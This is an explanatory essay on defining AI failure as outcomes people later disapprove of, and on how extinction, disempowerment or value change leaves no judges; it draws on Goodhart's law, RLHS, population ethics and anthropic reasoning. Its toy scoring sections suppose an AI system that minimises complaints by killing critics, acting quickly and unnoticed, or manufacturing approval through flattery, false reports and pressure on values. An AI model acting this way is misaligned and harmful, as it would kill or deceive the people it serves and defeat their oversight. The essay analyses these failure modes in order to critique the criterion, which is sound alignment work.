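# Judging AI failure by hindsight when catastrophe removes or changes the judges

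## What does it mean to define failure by later disapproval?

Under the later-disapproval criterion, an artificial intelligence (AI) system has failed if it brings about an outcome that people disapprove of afterwards. People using this criterion do not have to state in advance what people really want, which is the hard part of most other definitions, but they do need someone to be able to judge the outcome later. Some of the outcomes that AI researchers fear most, including human extinction, would leave nobody to ask, and others would leave people who cannot object or who no longer mind.

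Most writing on AI failure starts from the definition that a system fails by pursuing the wrong target, which comes from Goodhart's law. The later-disapproval criterion is easiest to understand as a response to a weakness in that definition.

### Goodhart's law and the true objective

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that wants good research. Because good research is hard to measure, the department counts publications and rewards staff for publishing more. At first this helps. But staff have limited time, and the count doesn't measure whether a paper is original or important, so they start publishing many variations on one paper. The number of publications keeps rising while the research gets worse. Neth also mentions similar cases, such as using step counts as a proxy for health.

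The publication count is a proxy, a measurable target that people optimise in place of what they want. Goodhart's law holds that optimising a proxy tends to break its link with the goal. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down when somebody starts to use it "for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on AI systems that are part of the world they reason about, lists four ways this can happen. The correlation may have been imperfect from the start, so that the highest scores are partly luck (regressional). It may hold in the ordinary range and fail at the extremes (extremal). Changing the measure may have no effect on the goal, as when someone warms a thermometer with a match and the room stays cold (causal). Other people may also game the measure (adversarial).

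Each mechanism describes a gap between a proxy and a goal, and AI researchers usually give each of the two a letter. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, supposes that humans have true values V and that a learning procedure gives an AI system a utility function U. A system that maximises U will tend to seek out places where U overstates V. This two-term form is still standard. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) has an intended goal G, a proxy M and a discrepancy ξ, with G = M + ξ. It models optimisation by considering only cases where M exceeds a threshold m, then raising m. In the "strong" form of the law, the expected value of G falls to its minimum as m rises.

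In a toy model from Neth, there are two goods, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. Limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. The true objective is V = x + y, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is U = x. Starting from x = 3, y = 3, maximising U raises x, which past a certain point requires lowering y, until y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25. This raises the proxy from 3 to 4.25 but lowers the true objective from 6 to 4.25. Starting from x = 2, y = 2, the same process raises V slightly, from 4 to 4.25, although the best available state would give about 6.64.

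Here V is a true objective, a fixed standard that the proxy is supposed to represent. Without V, the numbers in the last paragraph show only that x went up and y went down, not that anything went wrong.

### The case against a true objective

Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AI systems could learn human values, argues in a series of online posts ending with *Goodhart: Endgame* that humans have no such V. Humans are physical systems, and no part of the brain is labelled "utility function". An observer who wants to extract values from a physical system must first choose which atoms count as part of the person, in what surroundings to study them, how to infer wants from behaviour or brain states, what to do when the person wants different things on different days, and how to extend those wants to situations the person has never met. Steiner sees no privileged way to make these choices,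 and different choices can produce very different values. He calls the usual picture, with its fixed V, "Absolute Goodhart". He prefers "Relative Goodhart", in which one can only compare one set of inferred values with another.

Steiner accepts everyday uses of the law. In his favourite case, trainers rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought out of the pool, which taught them to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. On any sensible model of the trainers, they want a clean pool, so it does no harm to talk as if that were their true objective, but talking this way becomes a problem when sensible models disagree about what the objective is.

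A formal result supports the same conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer tries to split this behaviour into a reward function R (what the person wants) and a planner p (how the person gets from wants to actions, including any biases and mistakes). A pair (p, R) fits if applying p to R yields the observed behaviour. Every reward function fits, given a suitable planner. For example, a man who smokes every evening may like smoking and plan well, or he may hate smoking and always choose what he wants least.

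Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the second story, silly as it sounds. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the reasonable one, such as that the person wants nothing at all and just behaves this way. Their argument about simplicity is only semi-formal, since it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring length. They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions that observation cannot supply.

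One commenter on Steiner's series objected that arguments of this kind show that values are hard to infer, and that they may still exist. The objection has force, since Armstrong and Mindermann themselves speak of a "true decomposition" that the observer cannot pick out. Another commenter pointed out that evolution and neuroscience, as well as behaviour, provide evidence of what people want. Steiner would presumably answer that even the exact state of a brain can be read in different ways. The arguments therefore make it doubtful that anyone could use V to certify that a particular system had failed. That is enough to damage a definition of failure based on V, even though the arguments don't show that V does not exist.

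The first commenter also replied that Goodhart's law doesn't depend on V existing. The law works as an impossibility result, and someone trying to prove that a thing can't be done should grant the other side as much as possible. Even if we grant that humans have perfectly definite true values, optimising a proxy still goes wrong. The task is no easier if there are no such values.

Neth's paper shows that the warning requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, even one with gaps, rather than the exact numbers in V. In the model Neth studies, maximising the proxy drives every feature the proxy leaves out to its lowest possible value. Suppose that one of those features is above its minimum today, and that every attainable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Then maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they are today.

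This keeps the law useful as a warning that proxies go wrong, but it does not yet define what counts as going wrong. Even a ranking with gaps depends on someone's judgment about which states are worse. Steiner told the commenter that his real question was how to talk formally about misalignment without a unique standard for judging the results.

### The criterion and its four open choices

Steiner's own restatement uses disapproval in place of V. One kind of bad behaviour on his list is modelling people in a way they disapprove of, according to their "meta-preferences" (their preferences about how others should interpret them). He admits that this is circular and accepts it. The later-disapproval criterion similarly defines failure by disapproval, but the disapproval is of outcomes and comes after them.

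Waiting helps because people judge badly when they have to guess at consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a system's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For example, a shopper asks a chatbot for advice, gets a rosy description of a product, and gives the chatbot a high rating. The rating depends on the shopper's prediction of how the purchase will turn out, which the chatbot has influenced. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the system for making people optimistic. Once the product has arrived and disappointed, the shopper can rate what actually happened. Liang and colleagues propose collecting ratings only after evaluators have seen the consequences, as simulated by a model. More generally, people looking back know things that nobody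 knew at the start, including which of their own beliefs were mistaken.

Under this criterion, an AI system fails if and only if it produces an outcome o and the judges disapprove of o at some time t after o has come about. The judges are the people whose approval or disapproval counts. A judge's verdict is that approval or disapproval, whether or not the judge expresses it.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) formalizes a similar idea as one of several constraints in a model where a person's preferences change over time. In the model, τ is the whole course of events and θ_T is the person's preferences at the final time T. Unlike the criterion, which gives a yes or no, D(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied the person is with τ, looking back from T. It is high when the person would prefer some readily available revision of what happened. A way of acting is admissible only if D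 stays below a tolerance ε.

The exact statement leaves four choices open, and the first is who judges. Kanwal and Tran have a single user in mind. For an AI system that replans a city, the judges could be the officials who ordered the plan, the residents, or people born there decades later. They will not all agree, so somebody must also decide how much disapproval counts as failure. If most commuters are pleased but the families who lost their street are not, the criterion by itself does not settle whether the system failed.

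The verdict can also depend on when the judges are asked. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines that an AI system had invented the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2000. Judges in 2001 would probably have been delighted. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, judges at that point might call the same act a failure. If every later date counts, no success is ever final. Kanwal and Tran fix one date T for simplicity and mention alternatives, such as requiring endorsement throughout a period, but they leave the choice open.

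The phrase "an outcome that people *would* later disapprove of" can refer to an actual verdict, which is what people will in fact think, or to a hypothetical verdict, which is what they would say under conditions that do not hold, such as knowing all the facts. A survey can measure an actual verdict, but its respondents may never have heard what the system did. A hypothetical verdict avoids that weakness, but someone has to specify the conditions and work out what people would have said.

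The last question is how to count silence. There may be no complaint because a judge disapproves but is afraid to speak, because a judge knows nothing of the outcome and so has no view, or because there is no judge. Without a verdict, the system passes under the rule "a system fails if the judges disapprove" but not under the rule "a system succeeds only if the judges approve". The two rules agree as long as every judge approves or disapproves, which is probably why people seldom notice the difference.

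### Disapproval as definition and disapproval as evidence

Großmann objects to ever judging AI systems by their eventual results. An aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one can happen to cause none, so the outcome alone cannot show whether a system was misaligned. He draws an analogy to negligence law, where courts ask what a person could have known at the time. He argues that if "misaligned" just means that things turned out badly, the word becomes a catch-all, and no test could disprove the claim that a system was misaligned.

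Part of this objection doesn't apply to the later-disapproval criterion, which concerns outcomes and assigns no fault. A system can fail by the criterion without any defect in its design, just as a careful surgeon can lose a patient. But answering the objection requires choosing between two uses of disapproval that are easy to confuse.

On one definition, later disapproval is what makes something a failure, just as people's dislike of a film is what makes it unpopular. The judges therefore cannot be wrong about whether the system failed. It also means that if there are no judges, the outcome is not a failure, because nobody disapproves of it.

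In the other use, disapproval is evidence of a failure that would exist without it. If diners fall ill, that is evidence that the food was bad, but if there are no diners, the cook gets no such evidence either way. Similarly, when an outcome leaves no judges, we can't tell whether it was a failure unless we have other evidence. Liang and colleagues use hindsight this way. Their model includes a true utility, calculated from preferences that the person keeps throughout, and later ratings are valuable because they track it better than early ones do.

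Treating disapproval as evidence raises the question of what it is evidence of. The obvious answer is V, or at least some standard that does not depend on the verdict, such as the intentions or other targets fixed in advance that Großmann would use. This reintroduces a true objective for anyone who adopted the criterion to avoid one. Treating disapproval as the definition of failure does not require V, but it implies that a system that kills everyone has not failed, since no one is left to disapprove.

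Three kinds of outcome challenge the criterion. The first is removal, such as extinction, which leaves no judges. The second is disempowerment, in which people survive but can no longer steer what happens or make their objections count. The third is replacement, which leaves judges with changed values, or different judges, who may be content with an outcome that the people before them would have hated. Steiner raises a separate, more radical worry that the world could reach a state where describing people as having preferences no longer makes sense.

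## What does the definition say when nobody is left to judge?

After extinction, nobody is left to approve or disapprove. Whether the later-disapproval criterion classes extinction as a failure therefore depends on the rule for counting verdicts, especially how that rule treats judges who no longer exist.

Suppose an AI system must choose between three policies for a community of 100 people, all of whom are judges. A judge who later approves counts as +1, one who disapproves counts as −1, and one who is silent counts as 0. Under policy A, everyone survives, and 70 people approve while 30 disapprove. Policy B has a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that all 100 people live and approve. Policy C kills everyone.

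| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of disapprovals (fewer is better) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected net sum | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Average among survivors | 0.4 | 1.0 | undefined |
| Majority approval required | passes | passes half the time | fails |

Counting disapprovals is the most literal reading of the criterion, and it gives the worst result. Policy C ties with B at zero disapprovals and beats A, which 30 survivors disapprove of. No policy can beat C, because no policy can receive fewer than zero disapprovals. Almost any policy that affects a large population will draw some disapproval, so a system that chose policies this way would nearly always have a reason to prefer extinction.

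The net sum gives credit for approval, so C now loses to A by 40 points. But B beats A. If p is the chance that B kills everyone, its expected score is 100(1 − p), which stays above 40 while p is below 0.6. The system would accept any risk of extinction below 60 per cent to turn 30 complaints into approvals. Extinction also scores higher than any world with net disapproval. A traffic scheme that 40 people like and 60 people hate scores −20, so by this rule it is a worse failure than killing all 100 of them.

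Averaging among survivors gives the dead no score, which may seem more honest than giving them zero. For policy B, the average over the cases where anyone survives is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the chance of extinction were 99.9 per cent. For policy C, the rule divides zero by zero, so the system gets an undefined score, which can't rank below 0.4.

These three rules also fail when only some people die. Suppose the system carries out policy A and also kills the 30 people who would have complained. Expected disapprovals fall from 30 to 0, the net sum rises from 40 to 70, and the average rises from 0.4 to 1.0.

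### What number should a missing judge get?

An obvious fix is to enter −1 for each person who dies. Policy C then scores −100 and B scores 0, so A wins with 40. The system would still choose B if the risk of extinction were below 30 per cent. With −10 per death, it would accept only a much smaller risk. But nobody cast these votes, so whoever picks the number must either decide in advance how bad death is or guess what the dead would have said, in which case the verdict is hypothetical.

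Philosophers have a related dispute about whether to give an absent person a zero or leave their entry blank. Ingmar Persson holds that things can be better or worse for a person even in a world where that person never exists. Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's merely possible persons*, reply that his argument, as he states it, has false premises and is invalid. If nothing can be good or bad for someone in a world without them, their entry should be blank rather than zero. The comparison with the 100 judges is loose, because Persson's people never exist, whereas the judges did exist and could have objected to policy C beforehand. Still, anyone who leaves the entry blank has to explain how to compare a blank with a number, and the average among survivors doesn't provide a way to do that.

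### Requiring approval instead

The fourth rule in the table reverses the burden of proof, so the system fails unless more than half of the original 100 judges approve. Policy A passes with 70 approvals. Policy C fails because it gets none. Policy B passes only if everyone survives, so its chance of passing is 1 − p, and any risk of extinction makes it less likely to pass than A.

This rule solves the problem of removed judges. A critic counts as a missing approval whether dead or alive, so the system gains nothing by killing one. Under the other three rules, killing a critic removes a complaint from the count. This rule also doesn't require anyone to estimate what the dead would have thought or to assign a number to death.

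The repair works only if the total stays fixed at the original 100. If a majority of survivors were enough, a system facing 60 critics and 40 admirers could kill the critics and pass unanimously. With the total fixed, it would fail with 40 approvals out of 100. But a fixed total doesn't protect minorities. The system that carries out policy A and kills its 30 critics still has 70 approvals out of 100. Requiring unanimity would protect them, but hardly any policy would pass.

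The reversed burden also causes problems in ordinary cases. If a system quietly reroutes power to prevent a blackout, most people will never hear of it, so they won't approve of it, and the rerouting counts as a failure even though nothing bad happened. Requiring the system to tell people what it did could avoid this. That seems reasonable for important decisions, but not for the thousands of small ones a system might make in a day.

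The larger problem is that a system can get approval either by doing things people will approve of or by changing people until they approve of what it has done. Suppose a policy leaves 40 people approving and 60 disapproving. If the system can win over 11 of the critics by flattery, false reports or slow pressure on their values, it passes with 51. Killing a critic, frightening one into silence and converting one all had the same effect on the score when the aim was to have few disapprovals, but only conversion helps when the aim is approval. The reversed burden therefore removes the reward for killing everyone but leaves the system with a strong reason to manufacture approval.

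A looser definition of "judge" would make this worse. If the judges are whoever is alive later, the system could kill the original 100 people and raise 100 easily pleased successors, who would give it a perfect result. Naming the original people as the judges rules this out, but it doesn't address changes to those people's values.

### When extinction is slow

Policy C kills everyone at once, but extinction could also take decades, which would give people time to judge before they died. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts humanity as extinct only when no human is left alive. It treats a population's loss of the ability to reproduce as a separate, earlier event.

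Suppose an AI system makes the 100 judges permanently infertile, and they live for another fifty years and all disapprove. During those years there are 100 disapprovals, the net sum is −100 and the average is −1, which are the worst possible scores. The day after the last judge dies, the three scores are 0, 0 and undefined, as they are after sudden extinction. The verdict therefore depends on the date chosen, which the criterion leaves open. The system has failed if disapproval at any later time is enough, but not if only the final state of opinion counts.

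The criterion requires a verdict after the outcome, and nobody can give one after extinction. The last generation can judge only the infertility, which has already happened to them, and what they expect to follow. Their disapproval is enough to call the infertility a failure. It covers the extinction only if we count their prediction as a verdict, and that prediction can be wrong, since they might believe for forty years that a cure was coming.

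We also cannot count on having such an interval. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that extinction could occur without civilisation collapsing first, so people might have no period of visible decline in which to form a view. Conversely, a collapse might not lead to extinction. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so some could outlast their institutions and judge what had happened.

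The definition gives too much weight to speed. Two systems that both leave no humans alive get opposite verdicts because one took fifty years and the other an afternoon. Worse, a system that tries to minimise disapproval does better by acting quickly, and better still if nobody notices. Under the reversed burden, both systems fail unless the people the slow one is killing approve of it.

### The benevolent world-exploder

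Moral philosophers ran into the same counting problem in the 1950s, but with suffering instead of disapproval. Karl Popper had proposed that ethics should aim at the least avoidable suffering for everyone, rather than the greatest happiness, as utilitarians held. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is bound to reduce suffering, and a ruler who follows Popper's principle has a duty to use it. Smart took it as obvious that this would be wicked.

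The ruler follows negative utilitarianism, which, like counting disapprovals, adds up only bad things. An empty world therefore has the best possible total under both rules.

Smart noted that Popper had other principles, including one against tyranny, and that the "benevolent world-exploder" might well count as a tyrant. But he thought the case against tyranny rested on its effects, since even a kindly tyranny leads to misery in later generations. With the world-exploder, he wrote, "there is no long run to worry about". The later-disapproval criterion has the same weakness, because it relies on bad consequences eventually reaching someone who minds them, and extinction prevents that.

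Smart's own remedy was to count happiness as well as suffering. A traditional utilitarian can object that the ruler destroys a great deal of enjoyment. Taking the net sum instead of counting only disapprovals is the same change, and it helps for the same reason. In a footnote, Smart added that conscious experience may be so remarkable that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it, though he found the metaphysics of this feeling odd.

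In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) argues that counting the good things only changes the circumstances in which the theory recommends killing everyone. He defines traditional utilitarianism as the view that an act is right if and only if no other available act leads to a greater sum of well-being minus suffering. He collects cases that philosophers have raised against each theory, and most of them have a counterpart among the 100 judges.

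In one case, future life will contain more suffering than happiness. Traditional utilitarianism then implies that it is right to kill everyone painlessly, just as the net sum ranks extinction above the hated traffic scheme. In another, which Knutsson calls Suboptimal Paradise, the world has no suffering, but the theory still implies that it is right to kill everyone and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. Dale Jamieson described a similar objection in 1984, that a utilitarian cannot oppose painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people take their place. In our example, the system would kill the 100 judges of policy A, whose net sum is 40, and create 100 new ones who all approve.

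Negative utilitarianism implies that in a nearly perfect world where one mild, brief pain remains, it is right to kill everyone to prevent that pain. Similarly, a system that counts only disapprovals ranks extinction above a policy that 99 people like and one person dislikes, because extinction leaves nobody to disapprove.

Defenders of both theories can reply that killing everyone would almost never be the best option in practice, and Knutsson gives many reasons for thinking so. If only humans died, there might be more wild animals living bad lives, and no one to help them. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level in a wide range of areas, might kill everyone and then spread through space, creating far more beings that can suffer. On the traditional theory, a plan to replace humanity with an AGI could go wrong and prevent enormous amounts of happiness.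 Knutsson finds such considerations on both sides, and neither side is clearly stronger.

Whether or not such facts help the two moral theories, they do little to help define failure. If extinction is unlikely in practice to be the policy that produces the fewest complaints, we have less reason to worry about a system that minimises complaints, but a definition must still classify extinction correctly if it happens. Similarly, some utilitarians reply that people should develop firm dispositions against killing because calculating case by case leads to bad results. Knutsson observes that this doesn't change the standard of right action, so killing everyone could still be right. Likewise, engineers might sensibly give an AI system an absolute ban on killing, but they would base it on their own judgement about killing, not on anyone's later verdict.

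Knutsson concludes that the world-exploder argument gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism, because arguments at least as persuasive apply to the traditional version. He does not claim to have shown that either theory is true. He also finds the traditional theory's implications more objectionable, because he thinks killing to prevent harm, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, is easier to accept than killing to make room for happier newcomers. Readers may disagree with that judgment, particularly since he supports it with the view that no experience is ever positive, but the parallel between the two theories does not depend on that view.

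The debate has since moved to other cases. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Johan Gustafsson grants in a 2022 draft that many of the usual objections apply to both theories, and he looks for new ones that apply only to the negative version. The Center, an advocacy group, replies that the new objections also have counterparts against the other theory, and that these are worse. The case of the 100 judges depends only on the point both sides accept, that many objections apply to both theories. Adding approvals to the count changes which worlds rank below extinction, but some still do.

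### Is there a hidden wrong at all?

The argument so far has assumed that the missing verdicts matter because without them we lose the evidence or the basis for calling extinction a failure. Finneron-Burns gives grounds for doubting this in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma.

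Finneron-Burns examines these reasons using contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To reject a principle, one must be a person with a stake in the matter. She concludes that only the pain or death and the trauma are admissible reasons. People who would never be born have no standing to complain, and no person has a complaint based on the loss of civilisation alone.

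On her account, policy C is seriously wrong because of what the system does to 100 living people. Their deaths are facts whether or not anyone survives to deplore them. The silence afterwards therefore hides no further wrong, just as a murder is no worse because the victim's grandchildren will never be born to object. Using the world-exploder's painless weapon is also wrong on her account, because her list includes death as well as pain.

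This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks extinction is puzzling because nobody can object to it later. If she is right, we can say what is wrong with extinction by looking at the victims. But her reply doesn't support the later-disapproval criterion, since it relies on something other than later disapproval. A definition of failure that included killing people would classify policy C correctly without a later verdict.

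Her view also has a consequence that many people will find hard to accept. Suppose an AI system makes having children seem a little less appealing to each generation, so that humanity dwindles over several centuries and everyone dies old and content. Nobody dies early or suffers trauma, so if only those two reasons count, the extinction itself wrongs no one. The system may still have done wrong by interfering with people's wishes.

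Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute the premise behind this. They say Finneron-Burns and another philosopher, Johann Frick, both assume that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing, and so have no claim to be brought into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that neither moral theory requires this assumption, and that a contractualist could accept that future people have such a claim. If they do, extinction would also wrong the people it prevents from existing, and their absence would hide a wrong after all.

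Others would say that extinction is bad because humanity has value in itself, beyond the welfare of future people. On that view, the dwindling population would be a loss even if no individual had a complaint. *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) argues against such views on the ground that they inevitably run into conflicts between values. The dispute is open, and the example of the 100 judges can't settle it because everyone in the example already exists. But all the parties agree that killing the 100 is wrong, and none of them needs a survey of survivors to conclude this.

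### What survivors can infer from having survived

Missing judges also distort the evidence. Suppose a thousand separate communities each adopt policy B. About 500 die out, and everyone in the other 500 is delighted. A survey of every living judge would find 100 per cent approval and nobody who had experienced a disaster, so the survivors might conclude that B was safe.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, describe a bias of this kind in estimates of natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Scientists estimate how often these occur partly from traces in the geological record, but a catastrophe that wiped out our ancestors could not appear in any record we read. They call this unobservable region of history the anthropic shadow. They say that the absence of a crater from a 100-kilometre-wide asteroid in the last million years tells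 us little about how likely such impacts are, because we would not exist to find one.

The simplest model from Ćirković and colleagues has one possible eruption, which occurs with probability P. If it occurs, humanity survives with probability Q. People who exist today should put the probability that the eruption happened in their past at PQ/(1 − P + PQ). With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1 this is 1/11, while the real chance is 1/2, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. They conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly have killed everyone.

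Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that people who believe in an anthropic shadow leave out half of the evidence. He imagines a long series of generations on Earth, each facing the same chance P of an eruption. Jack, who lives late in the series, knows how often eruptions have occurred and that none was fatal. If eruptions are deadly, surviving generations will tend to have seen fewer of them than P would suggest. But the length of the series is also evidence that P is low. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so Jack should believe that P is close to the frequency he observes.

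In the simple model, suppose Jack's record covers 100 generations and shows eruptions in about one generation in eleven. If one eruption in ten is survivable, the chance of lasting 100 generations is about 1 in 10^26 with P = 1/2 and about 1 in 5,000 with P = 1/11. Jack's survival is therefore strong evidence against the higher figure. If P were 1/2, it would probably be about 5.5 times the eruption rate that survivors see, but Thomas objects that it doesn't follow from the rate they see that P is 5.5 times as high.

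Thomas answers the worry that Jack could not have observed a fatal eruption by adding Jill, who lives on Mars and would still have been alive to observe one. She studies the same record and has no anthropic shadow to correct for. Jack and Jill share all the relevant evidence, so they should reach the same estimate. Thomas admits that one step is open to dispute, because philosophers disagree about when people should match their beliefs to known chances if those chances also affect how many people ever exist.

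Thomas seems to have the stronger argument about long records, but the survivors of policy B can take little comfort from his result. Suppose they first thought it equally likely that the policy was safe and that it carried a 50 per cent risk of extinction. After surviving once, they should put the probability that it was safe at two-thirds, which leaves a one-in-three chance that they took the 50 per cent risk. Ten survivals would raise the odds of safety to about a thousand to one, but Thomas notes that we have no long record for new technologies. The survivors' unanimous approval doesn't change these odds, because all 100 of them would approve whether the policy had been safe or risky.

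## Can we ask what the missing judges would have said?

The most natural reply to these puzzles is that extinction is a failure because people would disapprove of it if they could see it. This replaces an actual verdict with a hypothetical one, so nobody has to assign a number to the dead judges. Hardly anyone would deny the claim, but the hypothetical judge could be any of three kinds. A survivor judges the outcome while living in it. An onlooker judges it from outside, or before it happens. An adapted judge has whatever values the outcome would have produced. Policy C kills all 100 judges, so there can be no survivor. An onlooker will almost certainly object to it, while an adapted judge might approve.

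### A survivor changes the case

If we imagine a survivor of policy C so that we can ask for their judgment, the system has killed 99 people instead of 100, and the survivor is judging a different outcome from the one where everyone dies. The survivor would no doubt be horrified, but partly by grief and loneliness, which nobody feels after policy C. If several people survived, they might also be relieved that humanity could recover.

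Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. Someone commits it by defining a fact in terms of what would happen under some condition, without noticing that the condition would change the fact. Suppose we define "the light in the fridge is off" as "anyone who opened the door would see it off". The light is off while the door is shut, but the definition implies that it is on, because opening the door switches it on. Shope took his main examples from theories of knowledge and said the same mistake occurs in ethics, including in John Rawls's definition of "good".

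The philosopher Jonathan Dancy described a case similar to extinction, in which someone with no friends or relatives dies suddenly, far from any help. In *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods*, Orsi points out a problem with explaining why this is bad by saying that people would grieve if they knew. If they knew, the death would no longer be solitary in the relevant sense, so the explanation would be about a different state of affairs.

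The swap is harmless for policy C, since a survivor would condemn that policy anyway, but it isn't harmless for every extinction. In the population that dwindles over centuries and dies out old and content, nobody is lonely at the end. An added survivor would be the only person with something to complain about, and their misery would count against a process that made no one miserable.

### Dispositions that vanish when tested

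A better defence is that the judges, while alive, already have a settled tendency to condemn extinction, and killing them only stops it from showing. Philosophers call such a tendency a disposition, and a thing can have one that never shows, as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever hits it.

On the traditional analysis, a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s. C. B. Martin published a refutation in 1994, using as his main example the "electro-fink", a machine that can be set to cut the current in a live wire as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire is live as long as nothing touches it, yet touching it would produce no current. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) calls a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as someone tested it. He imagines a sorcerer who likes a fragile glass and will cast a spell to toughen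 it the moment anyone strikes it. The glass is physically like the others from the same production line, so it is as fragile as they are, but it would not break if struck.

Lewis also discusses Saul Kripke's example of "killer yellow", a shade that instantly kills anyone who sees it, so nobody would have a sensation of yellow from a killer-yellow disc. Lewis replies that the disc can still be disposed to look yellow to observers as they would be if seeing it did not destroy their ability to respond.

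His repair holds fixed the property B that helps cause the breaking, which is something about the glass's internal structure. The glass is fragile if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if someone struck it and it kept B for long enough, the blow and B would together cause it to break. The full version adds that B must be the glass's entire contribution to the breaking, which rules out cases where the blow supplies a missing part. According to *In defence of causal bases* (2008), many philosophers consider this the most promising answer to Martin, although some doubt that it can handle dispositions with no underlying basis, if there are any.

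Lewis wrote about glasses and wires, so applying his repair to absent judges goes beyond what he claimed. The extension starts well because extinction resembles killer yellow in destroying anyone who would react to it. Let B be whatever in the 100 judges would make them condemn policy C, roughly their values and their ability to think. They have B until they die, so until then they are disposed to disapprove, and their silence afterwards doesn't make this false. B can be any property that would cause the disapproval, so it need not be the exact set of values that Steiner could not find in the brain.

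But it is harder to say what to hold fixed in a person than in a glass. Lewis rejects holding everything about the glass fixed, because a glass that stays exactly as it was cannot break. Similarly, a judge whose whole mind stayed the same could not learn about policy C or be appalled by it. We have to let the judge's beliefs and feelings change while the values stay the same. That requires separating what a person wants from everything else in the mind, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we cannot work out from behaviour alone which part of it comes from people's wants and which from the way they act on them.

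The larger difficulty is that policy C requires an impossible supposition. Lewis needs it to be true both that the glass would lose B if someone struck it and that it would break if someone struck it and it kept B. The second statement supposes something far-fetched but possible. For policy C, we would have to suppose that everyone is dead and that one of them can still judge, which is a contradiction. On the standard treatment of such conditionals, anything follows from an impossible supposition, so it would be just as true that the dead would approve as that they would disapprove.

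We can avoid the contradiction by changing the stimulus. Instead of living through extinction, the judge could read a full description of it. But someone who reads a description of an outcome is an onlooker, and this one has to read it before the outcome happens. (If an outcome changes people's values without killing them, there is no contradiction, because they could have kept their old values. Proposals to optimise for a person's initial values rely on this.)

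### Judging a world from outside

Philosophers have often judged worlds that contain no judges. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore described two worlds that no human being has seen or ever could see, one as beautiful as we can imagine and the other a heap of filth. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. He was disagreeing with Henry Sidgwick, who thought it irrational to aim at beauty that no human being could ever contemplate. But later in the book, Moore wrote that the value of unseen beauty is negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty.

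Richard Routley's last man thought experiment is closer to extinction. Lamb's *The Last Man* traces it to a 1973 paper. In the version in The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment the last man on earth*, one person is left alive, and humanity is certain to end when he dies. He spends his remaining time painlessly killing every animal, plant and microbe he can find. Intuitively, he is doing something wrong, and Routley argued that traditional ethical theories struggle to explain why. The later-disapproval criterion also has trouble with this case, because the man is the only judge while he is alive, he approves of what he is doing, and no judges remain after his death.

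Both examples show that an onlooker can reach a verdict on a world without witnesses, but they are weaker evidence of what makes that verdict correct. Readers would have the same intuition whether they condemn the killing because it is bad or it is bad because they would condemn it. Imagination can also mislead us, since anyone who pictures Moore's beautiful world is likely to enjoy the picture and may be rating that enjoyment instead of the world.

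Some philosophers hold a fitting-attitude account of value, on which a thing is good if and only if it would be fitting to favour it if one contemplated it. *No Good Fit* (Bykvist 2009) challenges this account with "solitary goods", which are good states that cannot exist if anyone favours them. One example is the state in which there are happy egrets but no past, present or future believers. This state seems good, but no one could be pleased that it exists, because being pleased that something is so, in the ordinary sense, involves believing it, and if anyone believed that there were no believers, that belief would be false.

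Orsi replies that a valuer need not live in the world being valued. A belief makes sense only if the believer and the thing believed could exist together, but contemplation has no such requirement. We can imagine the egrets, knowing that their world is not ours, and take pleasure in the thought without adding a believer to their world. In the same way, we can regret the solitary death in Dancy's example without adding a mourner to the scene.

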